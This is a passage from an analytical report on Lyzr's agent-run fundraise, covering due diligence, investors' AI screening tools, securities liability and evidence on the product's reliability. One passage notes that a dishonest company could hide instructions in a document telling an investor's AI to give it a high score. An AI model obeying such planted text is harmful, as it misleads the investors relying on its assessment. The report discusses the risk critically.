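Founders and pitch decks aren't independent sources either, and the company also fills the data room. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) divides due diligence into an exploratory stage, which combines the founders' information with the investor's own research, and a confirmatory stage, in which outside professionals often do the checking. An agent that answers questions in the exploratory stage doesn't make the process less independent if the confirmatory stage still takes place. Barnes objects to using the agent as the *main* source, and that objection applies only to investors who skip the rest of the process.

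A second reply is that an agent leaves a complete record. Founders and investors often remember a phone call differently, while a chat log shows exactly what the investor asked and what the agent wrote. This is an advantage, but the company keeps the log, so an investor who wants to use it as evidence should save a copy of each conversation at the time.

It is less certain that every investor gets the same answer. The model can answer the same question differently on different days, and a small change in wording can make the search return another document. A company can also treat investors differently on purpose, for example by using the investor scores in Lyzr's playbook. Still, prepared answers should vary less than answers two founders give from memory after dozens of calls.

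Finally, investors can read the contracts and call the customers themselves. This is the best answer to Barnes, but the company usually suggests which customers to call, so careful investors also look for people it didn't mention, such as customers who left.

### How an agent can mislead an investor

The right check depends on what went wrong. If the agent repeats an error in its source document, such as a wrong ARR figure, the investor won't catch it by asking the agent again or reading the document it cites. The investor needs a record from outside the company, such as a bank statement or a customer's confirmation of what it pays.

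An agent can also give a wrong answer from a correct document, for example by reporting a projection as a result. This is the easiest failure to catch, because the investor only has to open the source. An agent that names its sources, as Agent Sam did, is much safer than one that doesn't, as long as investors check the sources.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect because every sentence may be true. If an investor asks for examples of successful customers, the agent will find the company's case studies, which leave out customers who cancelled. A company may also have good reasons to withhold something, such as a confidentiality clause. The investor's best defence is to request complete sets instead of examples, such as a list of all the customers who signed in 2025 and what each pays now.

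The seller can also learn from the buyers. If 60 of 130 investors ask whether Lyzr depends too much on a few customers, the founders know what to prepare for the next meeting. If one fund opens the list of shareholders three times in an evening, the founders know it is keen and may hold out for a higher price. Ellison praises this kind of tracking for letting founders refine their story in real time, and Lyzr presents it as a selling point, boasting in Pulse 2.0 that SivaClaw read the room well. Founders have always drawn such conclusions from meetings, but they had to rely on memory and saw only part of what investors were reading.

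Even if the agent answers every question correctly, investors should treat a chat with it as a conversation with the other side in a negotiation. A fund can download the documents and study them on its own system, and it can wait to ask questions that reveal its price or its doubts.

### Proxy due diligence

Some investors barely check a company because they assume a better-known fund has done so. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence", a term they trace to a 2016 essay by Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark. Gurley warned new investors against assuming a company must be good because famous funds already owned shares in it.

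The practice follows from how venture funds make money. About 6% of investments produce 60% or more of the returns, so missing one great company can cost a fund more than backing several bad ones. Founders of sought-after companies can choose their investors, and a fund that asks hard questions about the accounts may lose the deal and get a reputation for being difficult. Each fund therefore has a reason to move fast and leave the checking to others, even though all the funds would benefit if someone did it.

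Fund managers also face little legal risk if they skip the checks. Aran and Packin explain that partnership agreements usually protect them from claims by their own backers for ordinary carelessness. A bad investment may be only one of 30 in a fund's portfolio. Employees and customers who trusted the company because a famous fund had backed it can't spread their risk in the same way.

Aran and Packin's main example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after raising over $2 billion. The venture firm Sequoia invested $214 million and didn't uncover the problematic ties between FTX and its founder's trading firm, despite describing its checks as rigorous. Tiger Global invested $38 million after hiring the consultancy Bain for due diligence. So hiring outside consultants doesn't guarantee that they will look for fraud.

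Aran and Packin also think the survey by Gompers and colleagues, which recorded ten reference calls and 118 hours per deal, is out of date. They write that investors cut back on reference calls and increasingly skipped background checks in the boom of the early 2020s. This claim is based partly on press reports and legal scholarship, so it is less precise than the survey, but the money pouring into AI companies in 2026 would create the same pressures.

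Relying on other investors can be sensible if somebody has done the work, since ten funds don't all need to read the same lease. But it makes a list of backers weaker evidence than it looks, because the list doesn't show who checked. Suppose each of five funds has an even chance of spotting a serious problem. If all five check independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 3% (0.5⁵). If four of them rely on the first, the chance is 50%.

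Accenture, a business partner, is the closest Lyzr has to a famous backer. The $400 million of interest, four times the amount on offer, could serve as another proxy, but a weak one. An investor may assume that the others have already examined the company, when investors usually express interest before they do most of their checks.

Fast answers could reduce proxy due diligence by making it easier for each fund to ask its own questions. A fund with two partners could put 100 questions to an agent in an evening, more than any founder would answer by phone. But the funds would all be questioning the same source, and if it is wrong, asking it 130 times is no better than asking it once.

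Speed also puts pressure on investors. Hellmann and colleagues found that slower firms were missing out on fast-moving deals. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which presents an AI system for evaluating startups, cites research linking time pressure and information overload to poorer investor decisions. An agent that supplies unlimited detail immediately could make both worse. Investors will be better informed if they use the time saved on questions to call customers and read contracts. In a popular round, they will more often use it to sign sooner, because a fund that spends an extra week on checks may lose its place.

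### What investors' own AI can check

Investors increasingly use AI of their own. The firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied use it to organize data-room documents, extract clauses from contracts and calculate measures such as customer retention from lists of transactions. Some use it to check a company's claims against public and private sources and look for signs of fraud. A few use it to critique the investment memo before the partners meet. These firms were early adopters, so the average fund probably does less with AI.

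People still make the final decision at almost all of these firms. Several had considered giving a model an indicative vote but found models too fragile or too ready to agree. One exception is a firm that counts its model as a member of the investment committee alongside two partners. Another invests entirely by algorithm, but it never leads a round and accepts terms set in advance.

These tools can also automate proxy due diligence. Some of the firms' scoring systems give founders points for having highly regarded investors, and one fund judges founders' quality by the track record of the company's earlier investors. If several funds score companies this way, one famous backer can raise a startup's rating at all of them before anyone has examined its accounts.

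In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) give the most detailed figures on this kind of checking. They describe a system used at Sapphire Capital Partners, a British fund manager that invests in young companies. A language model reads the pitch deck, searches the web and the company register, and scores the startup in six categories. Ordinary code then limits the scores for market, finances, customer traction and differentiation unless an outside source supports them. The limit is 60 out of 100 for more mature companies, which presumably include Lyzr. Such a company could score at most 73 overall if it had no outside support in any of the four categories, even with perfect marks for its founders and vision. In a second pass, the same model looks for contradictions and can only lower the scores.

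Tang and Carson tested the system on 20 new applications. Analysts took an average of 44.7 minutes to assess an application by hand and 18.9 minutes with the AI's report. They spent about half of those 18.9 minutes verifying and correcting the report. Two reviewers checked 240 cited claims and found that the source fully supported 84% of them. But 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reviewers found nine important issues that the reports had missed.

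This was a small study of first-round screening, with two authors from the fund and the same two analysts as reviewers. It still gives a realistic idea of how much work AI can save. AI cut the work by more than half, and checking its output became the largest part of what remained. An investor who receives a memo from SivaClaw should expect to do similar checking, and has more reason to because the seller's software wrote it.

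The system's scores for the fund's past investments also had a correlation of 0.45 with how well those investments turned out, compared with 0.38 for the model without the extra limits. The second pass provided most of the improvement. Tang and Carson warn that hindsight may have inflated these results, because the web searches could find news published after the investment and the model may have already known which companies had failed.

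The rule about outside sources can fail when those sources aren't independent, as in Lyzr's case. Many news sites report the $400 million figure, but they got it from Lyzr, from Bloomberg's unnamed sources or from each other. An AI that counts any web page as outside support could treat the figure as well confirmed. To avoid this, it would have to trace the figure in each article back to its origin.

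Some founders already tune their websites to the keywords they think investors' software looks for, according to Hellmann and colleagues. A dishonest company could go further and hide instructions in a document, telling the investor's AI to give the company a high score. Tang and Carson built in defences against this but didn't test them.

Other funds have their own systems. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes one that researchers at the Athens University of Economics and Business built for the fund Uni.Fund. In *Automate your venture capital deal flow instantly with AI agents*, Lyzr offers venture investors similar tools. If a fund used one of Lyzr's tools to examine Lyzr itself, the seller's software would be on both sides of the deal, a more extreme form of the problem Barnes described.

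Simple tests by a person are still useful. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework*, a checklist from the University of Tennessee, first asks for a live demonstration using the investor's own inputs, the gross margin on AI revenue, and the names of the three biggest customers, along with what they use the product for every day. It also recommends requesting server logs to confirm how much of the work is automated. The checklist treats any claim to have "solved" hallucination as a warning sign, and Lyzr's promise of "no hallucination of financial metrics" comes close to such a claim.

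### Liability for an agent's statements

US securities fraud law covers private share sales as well as the stock market. The main provision, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out material facts if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and almost any investor would consider a startup's revenue important.

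The rule applies to whoever "makes" the statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court defined this as the person or company with ultimate authority over the statement and how to communicate it. For an AI agent's answer, the company is the natural candidate, even if nobody read the answer before the investor did, because the company chose the documents, wrote the instructions and put the agent in front of investors. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent isn't a legal agent that could share the blame.

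In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, which the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

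The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and an investor would be in a weaker position than Moffatt in one respect. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website against another, but courts expect much more of a professional investor. If the agent stated ARR of $12 million and linked to a contract list that added up to $8 million, the company could argue that the investor was unreasonable to rely on the agent.

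Intent is a bigger obstacle, because to win under Rule 10b-5 an investor must show that the company meant to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. Software has no intentions in the legal sense, so a court would look at the people behind it. If a founder put a false revenue figure in the agent's documents, that would be ordinary fraud. If the model misread a correct table and nobody at the company noticed, intent would be very hard to prove.

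The conversation logs could change that, because a founder who reads them every week, as Lyzr recommends, may learn about a false answer within days. If the company then lets the investor go ahead without a correction, it can no longer call the mistake an innocent error. Never reading the logs isn't necessarily safer, since a court might consider it reckless to run an unsupervised agent that the company knew made mistakes.

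An investor harmed by mere carelessness can often sue under state law for negligent misrepresentation, though the requirements vary. The SEC can bring negligence cases under parts of the Securities Act, but not under Rule 10b-5. It can't investigate every startup, however, and Aran and Packin favour saving public enforcement for the most serious cases.

A company can often legally tell investors some facts and withhold others. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. An agent may therefore refuse to reveal what a customer pays. But if it tells an investor that revenue is growing fast and leaves out that the largest customer has just cancelled, the company could be liable even though the statement about growth is true.

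The contract for the shares matters more in practice than any of these rules. The company vouches for certain facts in the contract, and an investor who can show that one was false may not need to prove intent. The contract may also include a clause confirming that the investor relied on nothing outside the document. Delaware courts generally enforce such clauses between professional parties when they are clear. Federal courts disagree about whether they defeat a Rule 10b-5 claim outright or only count as evidence. If an agent's answer about revenue or customer losses is important to the price, the investor should have the company state the same fact in the contract.

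Investors who relied on one another have even less protection. Many American startups base their contracts on the National Venture Capital Association's model share purchase agreement, in which each buyer confirms that it isn't relying on the other buyers. A fund that skipped its own checks because a famous firm had invested would struggle to blame that firm later.

Companies must also be truthful about the AI itself. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when hundreds of contractors in the Philippines and Romania did the work and the true automation rate was effectively zero. Aran and Packin discuss the case alongside 11x, a seller of AI sales agents that they say displayed the logos of companies that weren't its customers. Benchmark,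 Gurley's firm, backed 11x.

Nothing suggests that people secretly wrote SivaClaw's answers. But claims about how much an agent did can be material when the company selling shares also sells agents. An investor who buys partly because the company says its agent ran the fundraise has reason to ask for the logs.

Lyzr built and ran its own agent, so it can blame nobody else for the agent's mistakes, except perhaps the supplier of the language model. A startup that builds a fundraising agent on Lyzr's platform would still be responsible to its own investors for that agent's mistakes. Its contract with Lyzr would determine whether it could recover anything from Lyzr, and software contracts usually limit such claims tightly.

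### Advertising a private share sale

Startups mostly avoid registering their share sales by using one of two exemptions in Regulation D, which treat public advertising very differently.

| | Rule 506(b) | Rule 506(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Public advertising | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Who may buy | Accredited investors, and up to 35 others able to judge the risks | Accredited investors only |
| Checks on accredited status | Company must reasonably believe the buyer qualifies | Company must take reasonable steps to verify it |

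Accredited investors include most venture funds and people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home. Companies traditionally raise money under 506(b), usually by approaching investors they already know or meet through a mutual contact.

An agent open to anyone is risky under 506(b), because it may discuss the offer with someone the company knows nothing about. In 2015 the SEC's staff accepted that a company or website could form a relationship with an investor online, provided it learned enough about the investor's finances and experience before presenting an offer. Having the investor tick a box marked "accredited" wasn't enough. An agent would raise much less concern if the company put it behind a login and granted access only after such a check.

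During the Series A, Lyzr invited interested parties to contact Agent Sam in a July 2025 release that anybody could read in Journal of Cyber Policy. Lyzr reviewed investors before giving them fuller access, but the agent could talk to them before that review.

Rule 506(c) allows such an invitation. The rule has existed since 2013, but many startups avoided it because checking investors' tax returns or bank statements was a nuisance. In March 2025, four months before Lyzr's release, the SEC's staff made verification easier. A company can now generally rely on a high minimum investment, $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for most institutions, if the buyer also confirms in writing that it is accredited and hasn't borrowed the money to invest. Venture funds investing $1 million or more could meet that standard with little paperwork.

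Lyzr hasn't said publicly which exemption it used. A Form D would show this, because the company has to mark the exemption it claims. It is also unclear whether the public could use SivaClaw in 2026 or only investors Lyzr had approved. No regulator or investor is known to have accused Lyzr of breaking the rules.

The choice matters to later investors because if a sale doesn't qualify for an exemption, the buyers can demand their money back, generally within a year of the sale. Lyzr had announced the completed Series A by 30 October 2025, so the deadline for any such claim over that round would normally have passed by the end of October 2026. For the Series B, the year starts only when Lyzr sells the shares.

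## Does the fundraise show that Lyzr's product works?

The fundraise shows only to a small extent that Lyzr's product works. It is some evidence that Lyzr's engineers can build an agent that answers questions about their own company, but weak evidence that a customer's agent will handle billing or compliance, which are harder in several ways.

Lyzr itself links the raise to its product's reliability. In the LinkedIn post that Pulse 2.0 reproduced, it gives three examples of work a company must get right: "Billing. Compliance. A nine-figure raise." Lyzr's website, *Enterprise AI Agent Platform*, displays the raise among its awards, with the captions "Agent-led fundraise" and "Agent-raised valuation". The second caption is hard to defend, since investors and founders negotiate a valuation and no named lead investor has confirmed this one.

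The argument works only if the agent did its part of the raise well. Nobody has published SivaClaw's error rate, and investor interest is a poor substitute because the investors were judging Lyzr's shares. A fund impressed by the revenue growth would overlook a clumsy chatbot. There is also a selection problem, because if the agent had embarrassed the company in its first week, Lyzr could have switched it off and never mentioned it.

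For the fundraise to show that the product works for customers, a customer's agent would also have to resemble Lyzr's own. Lyzr's engineers knew the documents and could correct a bad answer the same day, while a bank has old systems, messy data and a security department. Agent Sam also ran on Claude, which Lyzr's competitors can use too, so even a flawless performance wouldn't show how much Lyzr's software contributed.

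### Investor questions, billing and compliance

| | Investor questions | Billing | Compliance filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the task | A few dozen common questions about one company | Thousands of entries a day from several systems | Different rules and forms for each authority |
| Who notices an error | An investor, or a founder on the next call | A customer or accountant, often weeks later | A regulator, perhaps months later |
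| Likely cost | Embarrassment or a lost investor; occasionally a lawsuit | Refunds and disputes, multiplied if the error repeats | Delay, a rejected filing or a fine |
| Who finishes the work | Founders and lawyers | A clerk, unless the company automates approval | A specialist who signs the filing |

Lyzr's work for the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW) is a good example of the difference. WTW's billing staff used to collect data from five systems by hand for each entry. Lyzr built about 22 agents that gather and check the data, then give the biller one recommendation with a confidence score. A person must approve each entry before it enters WTW's main system, and automatic posting stays off until WTW's team is ready for it. Lyzr hopes that 70 to 80% of entries will eventually be posted automatically.

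This is a sensible design. Much as in the fundraise, the agent prepares and a person decides, but the volume is very different. If staff handle 3,000 entries a day, a 1% error rate produces 30 wrong recommendations daily, and a biller who has just approved hundreds of correct ones may stop looking closely.

Longer tasks also give errors more chances to occur. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a Lyzr research paper, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete only 36.6% of hundred-step tasks if its errors were independent. An investor's question may need only three or four steps. If each of WTW's 22 agents were right 99% of the time and any mistake spoiled the result, about 80% of the recommendations would be correct.

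### The claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel and colleagues propose a remedy. Their system breaks a job into small steps, gives each step to several models, groups the matching answers and picks an answer from the largest group. With an odd number n of models that each err with probability p, the chance that a majority is wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

Five models that each have a 5% error rate would together get a step wrong 0.116% of the time, and 13 such models would do so about once in a million steps. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million in tests on financial documents, customer support and contracts, which is exactly the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

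The calculation depends on the models making unrelated mistakes, and they don't quite. The paper puts the correlation between the errors of different developers' models at about 0.08. Its own formula for correlated errors then gives

0.92 × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004,

or up to 4,000 errors per million. Patel and colleagues conclude that 11 models could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they have the algebra upside down. Eleven models miss the standard even if their errors are fully independent, and 13 can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. The default settings add another weakness. The system accepts an answer once three models out of five agree, so a mistake that three models share never goes to the larger vote.

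The measured result is doubtful too. At a rate of 3.4 errors per million answers, someone would have to check about a million answers to expect even three or four errors, and the experimental setup doesn't include the number checked. The reported rate is also the same for all three kinds of work, which would be a strange coincidence in real measurements.

Voting is still worth using. Even 4,000 errors per million would be a big improvement on the 50,000 that the paper reports for a single cheap model. But as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make.

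### How the simulation engine tests an agent

Lyzr's other answer to the reliability problem is to test agents before release. Lyzr's *Inside the Agent Simulation Engine* (2025) describes an engine that combines personas, such as a beginner or an expert, with scenarios, such as a forgotten password. Ten personas and ten scenarios make 100 tasks, and a language model writes several versions of each. The agent responds to every version, and an evaluator scores whether it completed the task, invented anything or went off topic. The engine then suggests changes to the agent's instructions, which a person can review before the next round.

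In Lyzr's example, a customer-service agent for an online shop passed 78% of 100 tests in the first round. It had trouble with beginners, who didn't understand its jargon, and with non-native English speakers. After the engine suggested simpler language and step-by-step payment instructions, the pass rate rose to 94%, then 98%, then 100%.

Lyzr doesn't say whether each round used new tests. If the engine reused the old ones, the final score mostly shows that Lyzr fixed the failures it had already found. Even passing 100 out of 100 new tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, by the usual rule of thumb.

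Surendira has spoken of up to 10,000 tests per agent, while Lyzr now advertises 50,000 on its website, "scored to Six Sigma reliability". Six Sigma conventionally means 3.4 failures per million. Passing all 50,000 tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent's failure rate is below about 60 per million. Showing a rate of 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 tests without a failure.

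According to Vishwakarma, the engine was inspired by JEPA, a method the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed for learning to predict abstract features of the world. Lyzr describes a system that generates test questions and scores the answers. That is useful, but the description includes nothing like JEPA.

Nobody outside Lyzr is known to have tested whether agents that pass these simulations make fewer mistakes at work. The nearest thing to independent evidence is G2's *Lyzr.ai Reviews*, where 39 users gave the platform an average of 4.5 out of 5. Thirty-five praised its ease of use, 14 complained about the documentation and 13 about missing integrations. One product manager reported that response times to customers had fallen by 40%. But many reviewers were students or worked for small businesses. They mostly described how quickly they could build an agent, and few mentioned how often it made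 mistakes.

### What happened to Jazon

Jazon, the sales agent that Lyzr dropped in October 2024, impressed buyers at first but later disappointed them. Lyzr had released it around July as a free example of what its software could do. Surendira told GetLatka that his team promoted it online wherever people mentioned 11x, a better-known competitor that charged $70,000 to $100,000 a year. Lyzr was soon hearing from 400 potential customers a month, and 60% of those who saw a demonstration signed up. These sign-ups brought in the $4 million of contracted revenue within three months.

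But according to Surendira, Jazon couldn't reliably book meetings, which was what customers had bought it to do. Lyzr withdrew it around the time Amazon's funding would have run out for the earliest customers, who would then have had to pay for it themselves.

Jazon's failure is the best reason not to treat investors' enthusiasm as proof that a product works. Jazon's customers had signed contracts, a stronger commitment than investor interest, and the product still failed at its main job.

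The withdrawal was also less complete than Surendira suggests. On 8 November 2024, Lyzr (2024) announced Jazon 2.0, with automated follow-ups and meeting scheduling. An undated sales page, *World's 1st truly agentic AI SDR* (an SDR is a junior salesperson who finds leads), credits Jazon and a marketing agent with a tenfold rise in monthly appointments at the consultancy GoML. Lyzr still uses the name for a broader product that also books meetings, but *Jazon · Agentic OS for Sales*, which advertises it, gives no figure for how many. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so the new Jazon may well succeed where the old one failed, but Lyzr hasn't shown that it does.

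Jazon's failure is weak evidence of how well SivaClaw does its main job, answering investors who had already written in, because success there depends mainly on giving the right answer. Any success SivaClaw had with inbound questions also doesn't show that Lyzr has solved cold outreach. Billing is more like answering questions, since it doesn't require persuading anyone.

### Customers' results, and who vouches for them

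Lyzr's customers are a better test of its product than its fundraise, but nearly all the published results come from Lyzr.

| Customer | Result reported by Lyzr | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| WTW | Brokers handle 3.1 times as much work | Nobody named |
| Verifone | Average support session cut from 30 minutes to 15 | Nobody named |
| Crown Castle | Site permits 72% faster; $2.4 million saved a year | An unnamed vice-president |
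| AirAsia Move | Response times cut by 95% | An unnamed chief technology officer |

Some of these claims were carelessly edited. On its website, Lyzr credits its agents at the payments company Verifone with 50% fewer escalations to senior staff, but in the full case study the 50% refers to the length of support sessions. Both could be true, or one may be a miscopy of the other. The case study also ends with a leftover drafting note that "this version" feels closer to a proper enterprise case study.

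The Crown Castle results come partly from Lyzr's *Transforming Tower Operations with Autonomous AI Agents*, which says the mobile-tower company has four active agents but then lists three as live and a fourth as planned for the third quarter of 2025.

People who do give their names mostly praise the software's convenience or Lyzr's support staff. In Lyzr's *Customer Success Stories*, the founder of Sure People thanks the company for its enterprise support. Another Lyzr page, *Customers who trusted us with their next move*, shows the same endorsement with a 90% customer satisfaction figure that the founder doesn't mention.

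Lyzr's most prominent named supporters work for its investors. Kenneth Saldanha, who leads Accenture's insurance practice, praised Lyzr's "secure, explainable and compliant" agents in a press release quoted by PYMNTS. Nathaniel Puffer of In-Q-Tel, whose investment Axios (2026) reported in May, praised the agents' visibility and auditability. An auditable agent leaves a record of what it did, which helps people find mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

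Lyzr's counts of its agents and customers vary widely. It claims more than 1,000 agents in production on one page and over a million in *Your agents are moving fast*. Its website mentions more than 500 enterprises, but Surendira counted 32 large corporate customers in July. The bigger numbers may include free accounts and small experiments.

Lyzr also says that 85% of its projects reach production and that "Simulation is why." But in February, Surendira told SiliconANGLE's *Startup Lyzr.ai launches app builder aimed at moving agents to production* (2026) that 90% of customers go live, and he credited the consultants Lyzr sends to work with them. If he is right, a customer who buys only the software should expect a lower success rate.

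### How many company projects get past the pilot

A success rate of 85% would be far above the usual estimates, though many of those are shaky. Lyzr's favourite estimate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study by MIT's NANDA project. Lyzr cites the study on the page for a programme called the MIT Challenge as evidence that 95% of pilots never reach production.

The study's own figures are less bleak. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They found that 60% of organizations had evaluated specialized AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had a tool in production, so about one in four organizations that ran a pilot reached production. Critics objected to the small, non-random sample and the loose definition of success. NANDA also develops infrastructure for agents, so it has an interest in finding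 that existing tools fall short. The researchers also found that tools bought from outside vendors succeeded about twice as often as those built in-house, which favours companies like Lyzr.

Other estimates are higher. Patel and colleagues cite one survey in which 26% of AI initiatives got past the pilot and another in which 48% of projects reached production. They also report that 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI initiatives in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. They attribute this finding to MIT, but it came from S&P Global, as UT Ventures correctly says. These surveys cover different kinds of AI and define success differently, so none is a proper benchmark for Lyzr's 85%. Lyzr doesn't define a "project" or say when it starts counting one.

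Lyzr backs the claim with some money through its MIT Challenge. Its engineers spend 90 days building an agent with a large company at no charge, and Lyzr pays the company $50,000 if the agent doesn't reach production. At an 85% success rate, the guarantee would cost Lyzr an average of $7,500 per project. If half the projects failed, the average would be $25,000, which Lyzr could still afford if most of the successes became $250,000 contracts. So the offer shows some confidence, but it doesn't prove a high success rate. Applicants must also be ready to sign an annual contract or provide a case study if the project succeeds, so some of Lyzr's case studies may come from companies that agreed to this condition in advance.

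### What current models can do at work

Tests of the underlying models are more encouraging than the deployment surveys. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao and colleagues had one model play a customer and another play a support agent with access to an order database and a set of company rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91.9% of the retail tasks and 99.3% of the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, the successor test.

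The benchmark uses simulated customers and tidy databases, and its scoring isn't perfect. An earlier Claude model changed an airline ticket in a way that the rules permitted but the designers hadn't anticipated, and the benchmark marked it wrong. Consistency also matters more at work than in a test. An agent that succeeds on 92% of tasks, with independent errors, completes eight in a row only 51% of the time.

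AI agents used to be worse at office work. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested agents in a simulated software firm on 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and human resources. The best model completed 24% of them at first and about 30% in 2025. Those scores are too old to describe today's models, but it is still useful to know that the agents did worse at administrative and financial tasks than at programming, even though most people would find programming harder.

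This progress makes it more plausible that Lyzr's customers are getting good results, but it helps Lyzr's competitors just as much, because they can use the same models.

### What a buyer can learn from a trial

In December 2026, Lyzr was offering a 72-hour trial. A buyer that tried it on its own work could learn more about its problem from it than from anything Lyzr has published about SivaClaw.

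To test a billing agent, a buyer could give it 300 invoices that the buyer's staff have already processed, including some with missing pages or unusual terms, and withhold the correct results from Lyzr. If the agent gets all 300 right, its error rate on similar invoices is probably below 1%. If it gets 12 wrong, the buyer can check whether the errors were harmless or expensive, and whether the agent flagged them as uncertain. The buyer should also time how long staff take to check the agent's work, and run the same invoices through a competing product that uses the same model. That comparison would help separate Lyzr's contribution from the model's, which can't be done from the fundraise.

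UT Ventures recommends asking whether and how quickly the company can reverse an agent's wrong transaction. A buyer can test this by deliberately approving a bad entry in a copy of its billing system.

Three days is too short to test a month-end close, a change in tax rules or what happens when staff get used to clicking "approve". The 90-day programme is better for testing these, especially because Lyzr and the customer agree on the measures of success at the start. A buyer should insist that those measures include a maximum error rate, because an agent can reach production and still send out wrong bills.
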